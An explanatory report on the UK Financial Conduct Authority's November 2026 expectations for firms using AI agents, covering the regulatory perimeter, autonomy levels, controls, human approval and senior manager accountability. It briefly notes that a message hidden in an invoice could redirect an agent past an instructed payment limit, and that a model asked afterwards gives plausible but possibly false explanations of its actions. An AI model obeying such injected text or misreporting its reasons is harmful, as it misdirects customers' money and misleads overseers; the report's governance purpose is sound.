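# What the UK's Financial Conduct Authority Expects of Authorised Firms That Use AI Agents

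## What did the FCA publish in November 2026, and whom does it bind?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms in the United Kingdom treat their customers and behave in the markets. These firms include banks, insurers, lenders, payment companies, investment managers and financial advisers. The FCA's web page *Our approach to Agentic AI*, dated 24 November 2026, sets out what it expects of businesses that want to offer AI agents in financial services. An AI agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as moving money, rather than only giving answers.

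The FCA's page contains no new rules and is not itself binding, though a firm would be unwise to ignore it. It describes how the FCA applies existing rules to AI agents, and firms that hold FCA permission already had to follow those rules before the page was published. Technology companies without permission must obey an Act of Parliament that bars unlicensed businesses from much of finance.

### Permission, the perimeter and a savings account

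Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, nobody may carry on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. The Treasury lists the regulated activities in an order under the Act. They include taking deposits, advising on investments, arranging deals in them, managing other people's portfolios and broking consumer credit. Payment services have their own legislation and permissions. A business that holds permission for any of these activities is called an authorised firm (or regulated firm). Its permission covers only named activities, so permission to broke credit does not allow a firm to manage pension money. Banks and insurers get their permission from the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, but the FCA supervises their conduct.

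The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need authorisation and those that do not. Parliament and the Treasury set it, and the FCA enforces it. Anyone who carries on a regulated activity without authorisation commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and generally cannot enforce the resulting contracts against customers.

Suppose a woman with £8,000 in her current account asks an assistant on her phone about savings accounts. The assistant explains how an easy-access account differs from a one-year fixed one and lists some rates. A company can generally provide this information without permission. She then tells the assistant to go ahead, and it opens an account and transfers the £8,000 from her bank. The company behind the assistant is now starting payments from an account that a bank holds for her, which is ordinarily a payment service and needs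 permission.

The regulatory questions depend on who supplies the assistant. If her own bank does, the bank is already an authorised firm, and most of the questions concern how well it runs the assistant. If a technology company does, the product is a personal AI agent, meaning an agent that a consumer uses to act on their behalf, and the company has to find out whether it falls inside the regulatory perimeter. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out that an application that at first only presents financial information can later gain functions that bring it within regulation, so the company has to repeat its assessment as the product grows.

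Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, puts the line at the point where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. That works for the savings example and as a rule of thumb, but it is a little too neat. Financial advice is also among the activities that may need authorisation, and advice moves no money. If the assistant had recommended a particular investment fund for the £8,000, its supplier might well have been giving regulated advice before the woman agreed to anything. (A recommendation of a cash savings account is different, oddly enough, because the regulated activity of advising on investments does not extend to deposits.)

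So whether a system is an agent is a separate question from whether its supplier needs permission. The FCA works with three other regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* describes agentic systems as ones that can assess goals, plan workflows and carry out actions autonomously. According to PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here*, the regulators add in that paper that "information retrieval alone does not make a system an agent". By that definition, the assistant became an agent only when it could open the account and send the money. A program that books dental appointments is also an agent, but its maker needs no financial licence for the booking.

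### The year before the page

The FCA had settled on its general approach by the end of 2025. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that British banks were ahead of their European rivals in trying out agents for customer-facing tasks. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said then that the regulator would apply existing rules, naming the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for defined parts of a firm's business, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The same report cited forecasts by the research firm Gartner that 40% of financial services firms would be using AI agents by the end of 2026, but that companies across all industries would scrap more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear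 business value.

AI agents from outside finance arrived during 2026. The Mills Review, a July 2026 report to the FCA Board, had already looked ahead to more autonomous systems. The FCA's *Future evolution of AI technology* describes the review's scope as AI in retail financial services. By the autumn the regulators were dealing with actual products. On 30 October the members of the DRCF (the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the Information Commission) published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). They set out the work each had under way on personal AI agents and how existing law applies to these agents. They stated plainly that an agent's autonomy does not lessen the responsibility of the business that deploys it.

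Under that principle, a bank can't excuse an agent's mistaken transfer by saying that nobody at the bank decided to make it. The regulators' reasoning is that the bank chose to deploy the agent. A bank can hardly blame conventional software for a mistaken transfer either, but the excuse is more tempting with an agent because staff may not have chosen the transfer or even the steps that led to it.

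On 16 November the same four regulators published a letter to the Chancellor, the secretaries of state responsible for digital matters and for business, and the minister for AI (DRCF, 2026). They gave an update on their joint work and complained that, although some firms had approached them in good time and been helpful, contact overall had "not been consistently early or open" with all four of them (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). The quoted sentence names no company. Loosemore gives Meta's personal agent, Muse, as an example of the products at issue, and he reads the letter as a warning to all the large technology companies that have launched agents in the UK or are about to.

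It makes sense that the regulators wrote to ministers as well as to companies, because the FCA can enforce the regulatory perimeter but cannot change it. If personal agents do things that look like finance but fall outside the list of regulated activities, only the Treasury, which the Chancellor runs, and Parliament can add them. Loosemore thinks the regulators have got ahead of the government, which had published no position on agents that use public services for citizens.

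Eight days after the letter, the FCA published its page.

### What the FCA put on the page

The FCA addressed the page to regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It reported that firms are moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them, and that it is already talking to companies that plan to offer personal agents to UK consumers. Some of those products will need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop.

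*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the fullest press account of the page, reports that the FCA credits agents with widening access to financial tools and information, and with supporting productivity, competition and economic growth. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the regulator's concern that AI can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", and with it the protections consumers have for their money and data. For example, the woman with the £8,000 has one conversation with one assistant, and nothing on her screen shows when it becomes a financial service or whether anyone will compensate her if it goes wrong.

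According to Albu, the FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions "at speed and scale". Speed leaves people little time to notice a mistake and stop it. Scale matters because copies of one agent serve many customers, so a single flaw can misdirect the same payment for thousands of people in an afternoon.

The FCA warned technology providers and social media platforms more sharply, telling them to look at what their agents do, because calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. It listed payment services, financial promotions, "authorised information services", credit broking or intermediation, and financial advice as activities that may need permission. "Authorised information services" is Albu's wording and probably refers to account information services, in which a company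 reads a customer's accounts at other institutions. The FCA conceded that the legal questions can be complex, especially where a large language model draws on personal context. An assistant that has a user's salary, debts and plans will almost inevitably tailor its answers to that user, and the more closely an answer fits one person, the more it resembles advice. The FCA also expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information and advice their models generate, and to support those disclaimers with operational safeguards.

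Of regulated firms, the FCA asked for rather more. Put together from the reports by Albu, Business Quarter and Stan, its main requests are these:

- Accept that responsibility for compliance stays with the firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the AI system or bought it.
- Be able to show an understanding of how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and what controls those risks call for, both in real time and under stress.
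- Consider operational resilience, which is the ability to keep important services running or restore them in time, for the firm's own platforms and for those of its commercial partners.
- Meet the Consumer Duty: avoid foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need, support them in pursuing their financial objectives, watch how they fare, and put things right where necessary.
- Establish how customers authorise an agent's transactions, and whether they understand how much authority they have handed over.
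- Prepare for customers who send their own agents. The firm needs a way to tell that it is dealing with an agent, what consents exist, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help.
- Decide whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and weigh the liabilities that could follow.
- Work out which of the agent's activities need authorisation.

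Several of these requests would apply to any important computer system, but those about customers' own agents are new. For decades banks have designed their checks to confirm that they are dealing with the right person, and many have treated signs of automation as signs of fraud. The FCA is now asking them to plan for software that contacts them with the customer's permission.

Trade papers each led with the part that concerned their readers. Stan, writing for a technology audience, led with licences. Professional Adviser led with the responsibility of firms and their senior managers, and Insurance Post's *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (2026) led with what firms must tell their customers.

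The FCA also published separate guidance for consumers. Business Quarter reports that it describes different ways to authorise an agent, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits. The FCA also encourages consumers to check what protection they would have if a transaction went wrong and to consider what personal information they share. It plans to update its page for firms regularly and to hold an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, technology providers and policymakers.

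### How much force it has

What happens to a firm that departs from an FCA text depends on what sort of text it is.

Handbook rules are law for the firms they apply to. The FCA makes them under powers in the 2000 Act, normally after consulting on a published draft. If a firm breaks a rule, the FCA can publicly censure it, fine it, restrict or cancel its permission, and seek compensation for its customers. A private individual who loses money through a breach can often sue for damages as well, but the FCA left this right out of the Consumer Duty. A customer who thinks a bank's AI agent treated her in a way that breached the Duty would therefore normally complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles such disputes free of charge for consumers.

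Formal guidance explains how the FCA reads its rules. Some of it sits next to the rules in the Handbook, marked with a G in the margin where rules have an R, and some is published separately as "finalised guidance". Departing from guidance is not in itself a breach. A firm may satisfy the rule in another way, though it should expect supervisors to ask how. Following guidance gives a firm some protection, because the FCA's stated policy is not to take action over behaviour in line with the guidance current at the time, although a court could still read the rule differently.

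Statements of expectation include speeches, letters to chief executives and many web pages. The FCA cannot fine a firm merely for falling short of one, but supervisors can ask about it, and the statement can later matter as evidence. Whether a firm has breached the Consumer Duty depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. If a bank lost its customers' money in 2027 through payments that agents had instructed, it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because the FCA had publicly asked it in November 2026 to consider whether to accept such payments at all.

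The November page is a statement of expectations, which is the FCA's own word for its contents. Albu calls it guidance, which is fair in ordinary English, and a lawyer could perhaps argue that a standing web page about how the rules apply meets the Act's rather broad definition of the term. The classification makes little difference, because guidance would not bind firms either, and the page offers them little protection when so much of it consists of things to consider. A firm that can prove it followed an instruction has a stronger claim to protection than one that thought about a question, particularly if the second firm came to the wrong answer.

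Most of the Handbook does not apply to technology providers and social media platforms without permission, and neither do the requests about senior managers and the Consumer Duty. The Act still applies to them directly, with its criminal penalties, and the FCA said on the page that it will use its powers to intervene, if necessary, where a company offers regulated services without authorisation. The Act also restricts financial promotions, meaning invitations or inducements to invest, borrow and so on. Broadly, a business may issue one only if it is authorised or if an authorised firm has approved the content. This is a particular risk for platforms, because an agent that chats with users about what to do with their savings could produce a great many promotions.

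The FCA can discipline an authorised firm for breaking a rule, but not for departing from a web page. Suppose the woman's bank supplied the assistant, and it sent £8,000 of her money to the wrong account. The FCA would have to identify a rule and show that the bank had broken it, perhaps by giving the assistant more freedom than the bank's controls could handle, or by giving her no way to reach a person who could stop the payment.

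## How much may an agent do alone, and what controls must surround it?

No FCA rule limits how much an agent may do alone. A bank may in principle let an agent move customers' money on its own, but the bank's controls must suit that much autonomy. The FCA's November request covers the agent's autonomy, its risks and the controls that will manage those risks, in Albu's words, "in real time and in stress situations".

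A firm can misjudge an agent's autonomy if it relies on the description in a project plan. For example, staff at a bank may describe an agent as one that drafts payments, but if the login they gave it can also release payments, the agent can release them even if nobody intended it to. Mills (2026) says in *The Mills Review* that the regulatory significance of an agent depends on what the firm allows it to do, how much it decides for itself, and where human approval sits. He adds that the product's label is little help because people now call even older rules-based workflows "agentic". In the regulators' 2024 survey, according to The Stack, 46% of firms reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, mainly because they understood bought-in models less well than their own, while 34% reported a complete understanding.

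To assess the risks, a firm has to consider what each of the agent's possible actions could cost and whether anyone could undo it. Moving £8,000 between two accounts that a customer holds at the same bank is easy to undo. Locking it into a one-year fixed account may not be, since the terms often bar early withdrawal. A payment to a stranger's account at another bank usually arrives within seconds, and the money may be gone an hour later. Mills expects retail finance to sort tasks into tiers on this basis, with more automation for routine actions that are easy to reverse and stronger controls for actions that are high in value or matter to the customer's outcome. One agent may well perform actions in several tiers, so a single risk rating for the whole agent is not very informative.

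"In real time" means that firms cannot rely only on checks made after the event. A compliance team that reviews a sample of payments each month will eventually find a faulty agent, but a block in the payment system stops a faulty payment before the money leaves.

Stress can start inside the firm, with an outage or a cyberattack, or in the market. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned about market stress in November. It said autonomous systems could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Mills describes a retail version, which he calls theoretical, in which money could move continuously if enough people delegated their savings to agents that each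 optimised for their own customer.

Limits on each customer are therefore not enough for a bank. With a cap of £10,000 per customer per day, if a rumour about the bank sets off agents acting for 20,000 customers in the same hour, up to £200 million could leave without breaching the cap. The bank would also need a limit on the total, and a plan for what to tell customers when the agents reach it.

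### One transfer, five human roles

The Mills Review sorts AI systems by what the human still does. Its autonomy spectrum, which cites *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025), runs through five human roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Suppose the woman in the earlier example, who has £8,000 in her current account, uses an assistant supplied by her own bank.

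As an operator, she uses the assistant as a tool. She asks how an easy-access account differs from a one-year fixed one, it summarises the terms, and she does everything else herself. The main risk is a wrong answer. The bank can control this by checking answers against the terms before launch and checking samples afterwards.

When the assistant acts as a collaborator, she works through the problem with it. She mentions that she may need £2,000 for a new boiler in the spring, so the assistant drops the accounts that would lock up all her money. When it assumes she pays no tax on interest, she corrects it. Mills sees a risk, in this role and the next, that the system will start to influence people much as an adviser would and that they will challenge it too little. The bank still checks outputs, but it now has to review whole conversations, because each answer may be accurate while the conversation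 as a whole leads her to a poor choice.

In the confusingly named consultant role, the assistant leads and the human is the consultant. The assistant builds a plan to put £6,000 in the fixed account and £2,000 in the easy-access one, and asks for her preferences along the way. Mills isn't entirely consistent about what happens next. In his summary the AI recommends and the human decides, but in a later passage the system carries out tasks and seeks guidance when necessary. The difference matters a lot to a bank because the agent could move money in the second version, so a firm that classifies an agent as a "consultant" should record which version it means.

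Once a customer's role is to approve, the AI assistant fills in the applications, sets up the transfers and waits for the customer to tap a button. Much of the control therefore has to be in place before that tap. The bank must decide which accounts the assistant can open, which payees it can use, and what the confirmation screen shows.

As an observer, she gives one standing instruction, such as to keep £2,000 readily available and the rest wherever the bank pays the most interest. The assistant moves her money whenever rates change and logs each transfer, and she checks the log occasionally. Nobody checks individual transfers before they take effect, so the bank has to rely on limits it set in advance, monitoring that detects bad results, and the ability to restore her earlier position. Mills sees the deepest problems at this level, in consent, accountability, auditability and redress.

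The spectrum does not distinguish between the customer and the firm's staff, which matters in this example. The customer may be an approver while the bank's staff are only observers, since no employee sees her transfer before it goes out. With an agent that settles insurance claims, an employee may approve each payment and the customer sees nothing until the money arrives. A firm has to place both its customers and its staff on the spectrum, and a customer's approval does little to show that the firm itself was in control.

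An agent may not stay at the level of autonomy the firm first gave it. Mills doesn't expect every use to reach full autonomy, which he thinks would fit poorly with current rules and public opinion. But he also cites measurements by the research group METR of the length of software task, in human working time, that leading models can finish alone about half the time. That length rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. These figures cover only software work, and a 50% success rate would be far too low for payments. Still, the trend means that a supplier's upgrade can let an agent do much more between human checks, even if nobody at the bank has changed its permissions.

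### What firms had allowed by October 2026

The best evidence of how much UK firms let agents do alone is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

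The regulators used four levels of their own, which match the Mills roles only roughly. A firm could report several.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Roughly how many of the 105 | Nearest human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% | 84 | Operator, collaborator or consultant |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 | Observer, but of a narrow task |
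| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 | Approver |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 | Observer |

The 46% deserves more attention than the 2% that drew the headlines, which represents about two firms. An agent that sends a reminder when a loan payment is three days late may not need anyone's approval, and it is safe because its rules leave it so little to decide. Whether the other agents in that group are equally harmless depends on how tight their rules are, which the percentage doesn't measure.

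Most agents also did work that did not directly involve customers' money. The most common uses were office productivity and writing software. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% used them, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive actions such as executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes. A Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades.

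The regulators cautioned that the results describe the firms that took part and are not a comprehensive assessment of the sector. They also warned against reading too much into the rise in overall AI use, from 58% of firms in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, because the respondents and the scope changed. The answers are self-reported, and firms with a lot of AI to describe may have been more likely to finish the long version of the survey, which would push the agent figures up. The 2024 survey's figure of 2% for fully autonomous AI doesn't show that nothing has changed, because that survey counted uses of AI and this one counts firms.

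Other surveys report quite different figures. In June 2026, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reported. Much of the difference from the UK figures probably comes from how each survey defined autonomy. A global survey summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon found that about 21% of firms had moved past the pilot stage with agents. It linked higher autonomy to products with enough built-in financial rules and risk thresholds for firms to trust them with "well-defined, repeatable tasks".

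The survey's figures on governance are more worrying than those on autonomy. Of the firms that completed it, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about as many reported testing for leakage or reviewing their systems periodically. These figures cover AI in general, so the firms that give agents the most autonomy may be the ones that monitor them. But a firm that doesn't monitor its AI will struggle to show the FCA that it has any real-time control.

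### The controls and the rules behind them

The FCA's request gets its legal force largely from the Senior Management Arrangements, Systems and Controls sourcebook (SYSC), a part of the FCA Handbook written long before banks could buy AI agents. Under SYSC 4, a bank or investment firm must have robust governance, with clear lines of responsibility, effective processes to identify, manage, monitor and report its risks, and sound internal controls, including safeguards for its information systems. These must be proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of the business. Other chapters cover staff (SYSC 5), compliance and financial crime (SYSC 6), risk (SYSC 7), records (SYSC 9) and operational resilience (SYSC 15A). The details vary by type of firm. For instance, insurers have parallel general duties in SYSC 3, and payment companies get most of their governance duties from separate payments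 legislation.

Firms complained that rules this general were hard to apply to AI. The House of Commons Treasury Committee took up the complaint early in 2026 and recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, its contacts with industry and its testing programmes for firms. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), divides the contents into the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and have evidence ready.

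On 30 November the FCA again outlined good and poor practice, this time adding that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). It updated the October publication the next day. These examples, like the November page, are not rules.

Access rights come first among the controls, because an agent cannot misuse a system it cannot reach. An assistant that compares savings accounts needs to read product terms and the customer's balance, but it does not need to change her address. If it could do that and also order a new card, a fraudster could exploit it to have a card sent to an address of their choosing. Each agent should also have its own identity. If it borrows an employee's login, nobody can tell afterwards which of the two acted. SYSC 4's requirement for safeguards around information systems is the obvious basis for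 these controls. Firms already use some of them in cyber defence. When the FCA asked firms how they use the most advanced AI models there, they described limits on what models may do, human approval for higher-risk actions, and controls on access to sensitive systems and data, as Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports. The law firm A&O Shearman stresses that this exercise only summarised what firms said and set no new expectations.

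Transaction limits restrict how much harm an agent can do with the access it has. They can cap single payments, daily totals or the number of new payees, and under SYSC 7 they should reflect how much risk the firm has decided to tolerate. A £500 cap in the payment system holds whatever the model produces, whereas an instruction telling the model to "never send more than £500" works only as long as the model follows it, and a message hidden in an invoice may get it to do something else. Since 2018, investment firms that trade by algorithm have had to set maximum order values and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. SYSC contains no similar list of specific controls for agents that deal with retail customers.

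SYSC 9 requires firms to keep orderly records that let the FCA check whether they have complied with its rules. For conventional software, a record of the transaction is often enough, because anyone can rerun the program and get the same result. Rerunning a language model may give a different result. Models can also give different answers to similar questions, as Mills notes, and a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another. So the bank should record, at the time, what the customer asked, what information the agent used, which version of the model was running, each step it took, and who approved what. Asking the model afterwards why it sent the money is a poor substitute, because it will produce a plausible explanation whether or not that was the cause.

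Testing has to cover what an agent does as well as what it says. Before launch, a bank can run the agent in a copy of its systems with imaginary money to see what it does when a customer's instruction is ambiguous, when two accounts have nearly the same name, or when the connection fails after the money has left one account but before it reaches the other. Testing continues after launch because products, fraud patterns and customers change, and a model that did well in March may do worse in September, a problem known as model drift. Mills concludes that assurance for higher-risk uses cannot be a one-off exercise. Some newer models keep learning after deployment, which makes them even harder to test and audit. *Agents of Change* (2026), a report by the technology trade association techUK, lists behavioural drift among the governance challenges firms are still working through. SYSC 4 requires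 firms to monitor risks, but they must judge for themselves how often to retest.

Escalation means handing a case from the agent to a person. The firm has to choose the triggers, such as a payment above the limit, a customer who sounds distressed, or contradictory instructions. It also needs somebody with the time, knowledge and authority to decide the case, and SYSC 5 requires staff to have the skills their jobs demand. If a bank runs its agent all night but staffs its escalation desk only from nine to five, nobody can take the agent's cases for sixteen hours a day. The safest arrangement is probably for the agent to wait until somebody answers, although waiting may be the worst option when a transfer is half finished.

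Shutting down an agent can be hard because a regulated service may depend on it. The law firm CMS, writing while the Mills Review was still taking evidence, suggested that firms ask whether they could suspend an agent without disrupting their regulated services. SYSC 15A requires the banks, insurers, payment companies and larger firms it covers to identify their important business services, set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each, and test whether they could stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. Suppose a bank has moved most of its payment queries to an agent and cut the team that used to handle them. If the agent starts misdirecting payments, the bank must choose between losing customers' money and shutting down the service. The bank therefore has to plan for a shutdown while it still employs people who know how to do the work by hand.

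Besides stopping the model, a firm that switches off an agent has to cancel any payments the agent has already queued, which would otherwise still go out, and revoke its access rights. Some of the shutdown controls may belong to other companies. The DRCF paper on agentic AI gives the company that makes the model a role in monitoring and emergency controls, the company that builds a system on it the job of adapting those tools, and the firm that deploys the system the job of overseeing it in operation.

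### Does human approval work?

Human approval is the control firms mention most readily, and 22% of surveyed firms had agents that need it for certain actions. Mills calls oversight important but "not a simple safeguard". He writes that it weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time and effort on each application and more often just followed the AI's recommendation. This challenges the usual view of human approval, because it suggests that improving an agent may make the person who checks it worse at checking.

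Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. Few of those experiments resemble a bank's payments desk, and they predate today's agents. They also measured overall accuracy, whereas a bank may accept slightly worse decisions on average if a human catches a disastrous payment. Still, the results suggest that adding a person can make decisions worse.

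There is less evidence about agents in particular, and it comes mostly from programming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still paying attention, but they watched and stepped in when something looked wrong instead of approving each step. That may be sensible with code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, but it would be less sensible with payments.

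Attention fades when a reviewer has little time and rarely finds an error. An employee who approves 600 payments in an eight-hour shift, for example, has 48 seconds for each. If the agent gets one in 3,000 wrong, the employee will see an error about once a week. Almost anyone would start approving payments without reading them. The bank's records would still show that a person approved every payment, but not whether that person had read them.

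A bank can find out which it was by slipping deliberate errors into the queue, as airport security services do with images of weapons on baggage scanners, and counting how many the approvers catch. It can also track how long they take and how often they refuse. It can send them fewer cases by requiring approval only for actions that are large or hard to reverse and leaving the rest to limits and monitoring. Mills asks firms to decide what reviewers should see and how to record their challenges. What they see matters because an approver who gets only the agent's own summary of an invoice cannot check the invoice itself.

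The same goes for the customer who approves. If the screen reads "Move your savings to a better rate?" and the woman taps yes, she has agreed to a description the assistant wrote. If it shows the amount, the name of the receiving account and the date she can next withdraw the money, she at least has a chance of noticing that £8,000, including her boiler money, is about to go into the fixed account.

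## Which senior manager answers for an agent's actions?

When a bank's agent sends money to the wrong account, the FCA can look beyond the employee who approved the payment to the executive who runs that part of the business. There is no senior manager role specifically for AI. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, UK regulators asked the industry a few years ago whether AI needed its own prescribed responsibility, a duty that a firm must assign to a named senior manager, and the feedback was against it. The manager in charge of retail lending therefore answers for the AI used there, even though their job description has not changed.

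Under the Senior Managers Regime, that manager can be penalised for the agent's mistakes only if they failed to take reasonable steps. So far, neither the FCA nor firms have much experience of what those steps are when an agent does the work.

### How the regime works

Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, because regulators had struggled to discipline senior bankers who could each say that a failure was somebody else's job. It has covered banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other firms authorised under the 2000 Act since 2019. (Its full name is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The certification part concerns less senior staff who could do significant harm, and the firm itself must vet them every year.)

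A person needs the regulator's approval before taking up a senior management role. In most firms these roles include the chief executive, executive directors, the chair, the head of compliance and the officer who reports suspected money laundering. Banks, insurers and larger firms of other kinds also need approval for a chief risk officer, a chief operations officer and anyone else with overall responsibility for a business area.

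A firm submits a statement of responsibilities with each application to approve a senior manager, setting out what that person will manage. Larger firms also keep a map of how the statements fit together. An investigator will ask for these documents first, so a firm should be able to point to where they cover its agent's work.

The statutory duty of responsibility connects the manager to the firm's failures. Under section 66A of the 2000 Act, the FCA can take action against a senior manager if:

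- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the breach occurred; and
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach or stop it.

The FCA has to prove all three. Parliament legislated in 2013 to make senior bankers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped that requirement in 2016. The FCA also says in its guidance on the duty that it will judge managers by what a competent person would have done at the time, without hindsight.

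The conduct rules give the FCA a separate ground for action, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. Four of them apply only to senior managers, who must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively and complies with regulatory requirements. If they delegate, they must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee that person effectively. They must also tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. A manager can break these rules even if the firm has broken no rules, but only if the manager is personally at fault, either by acting deliberately or by falling below a reasonable standard. Where the Consumer Duty applies, senior managers, like other staff, must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

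Whichever ground it uses, the FCA can fine a manager, censure them publicly, suspend or restrict their approval, or ban them from the industry.

In law, the FCA must prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps, though commentators often write that the manager must be able to "show" them. Supervisors still ask for an explanation long before a case reaches a tribunal, and a manager with no records will find it hard to dispute the FCA's version of events.

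The best-known technology case predates AI agents. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, whose conduct rules match the FCA's, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the company that ran the new system, and had relied too heavily on that company's assurance that it was ready. The regulator didn't need to show that he had caused the fault.

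### Firms outside it, and the changes of 2026

Payment institutions and electronic money institutions fall outside the regime, which applies only to firms authorised under the 2000 Act. The FCA still checks that the people who run these institutions are fit to do so, but those people have no statements of responsibilities and owe no duty of responsibility. If one of these institutions also holds permission under the 2000 Act, for example to lend, the regime covers it. Appointed representatives, which do regulated business under another firm's permission, are mostly outside the regime too, and that firm answers for them.

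The gap is awkward for agents because moving money is one of the FCA's biggest worries. Suppose a bank and a payment app each run the same agent, and it makes the same mistake with a customer's £8,000. The FCA could ask which of the bank's senior managers had failed to take reasonable steps. It could also pursue the company behind the app, but that company's executives would have no equivalent duty for the FCA to enforce.

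The regulators and the Treasury are reforming the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, mainly to reduce paperwork. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lists the first phase's topics, including criminal record checks, regulatory references, statements of responsibilities and the thresholds above which a firm faces the fuller "enhanced" requirements. AI is not on the list. According to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead*, most of the changes took effect on 24 April and the rest on 10 July and 1 September.

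One of the reforms could easily matter to a firm with agents. When a senior manager leaves suddenly, the firm now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a successor, whereas before it had to obtain approval within that time (A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on reforms to the SMCR* (2026)). The successor may do the job while the regulator decides, but the senior manager conduct rules apply in the meantime (Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*). So a successor who takes over responsibility for an agent has to control it from the start, and should ask for a proper handover.

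The second phase needs amendments to the 2000 Act. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* proposes to shorten the three-month deadline for deciding applications. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that in April the FCA expected to consult on its own part later in the year.

### What the November page adds

The page restates the law that a firm and its senior managers are accountable for an agent's actions, even if they bought the agent. Albu's account of the page does not use the phrase "reasonable steps" or mention escalation, but managers have obligations on both. The reasonable-steps test is in the Act and the conduct rules, and controlling a business effectively includes having a way to escalate problems. The page adds a request that firms show they understand an agent's autonomy, risks and controls. A manager who cannot explain these things about an agent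 in their area will now have trouble arguing that they acted reasonably.

HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some people in the industry think it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand, and that the FCA replied that it is reasonable to expect comprehension from a senior manager. The two sides may be closer than they sound. Charlotte Hill, a partner at Charles Russell Speechlys (2026), sees a strong case for allocating accountability for AI more clearly, particularly in larger firms, but distinguishes this from requiring one person to understand every technical detail. A lending director needn't know how a language model computes its next word, but does need to know what the agent can decide alone, which borrowers it handles badly, how anyone would notice a problem, and who can stop it.

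### Four hundred refusals in a weekend

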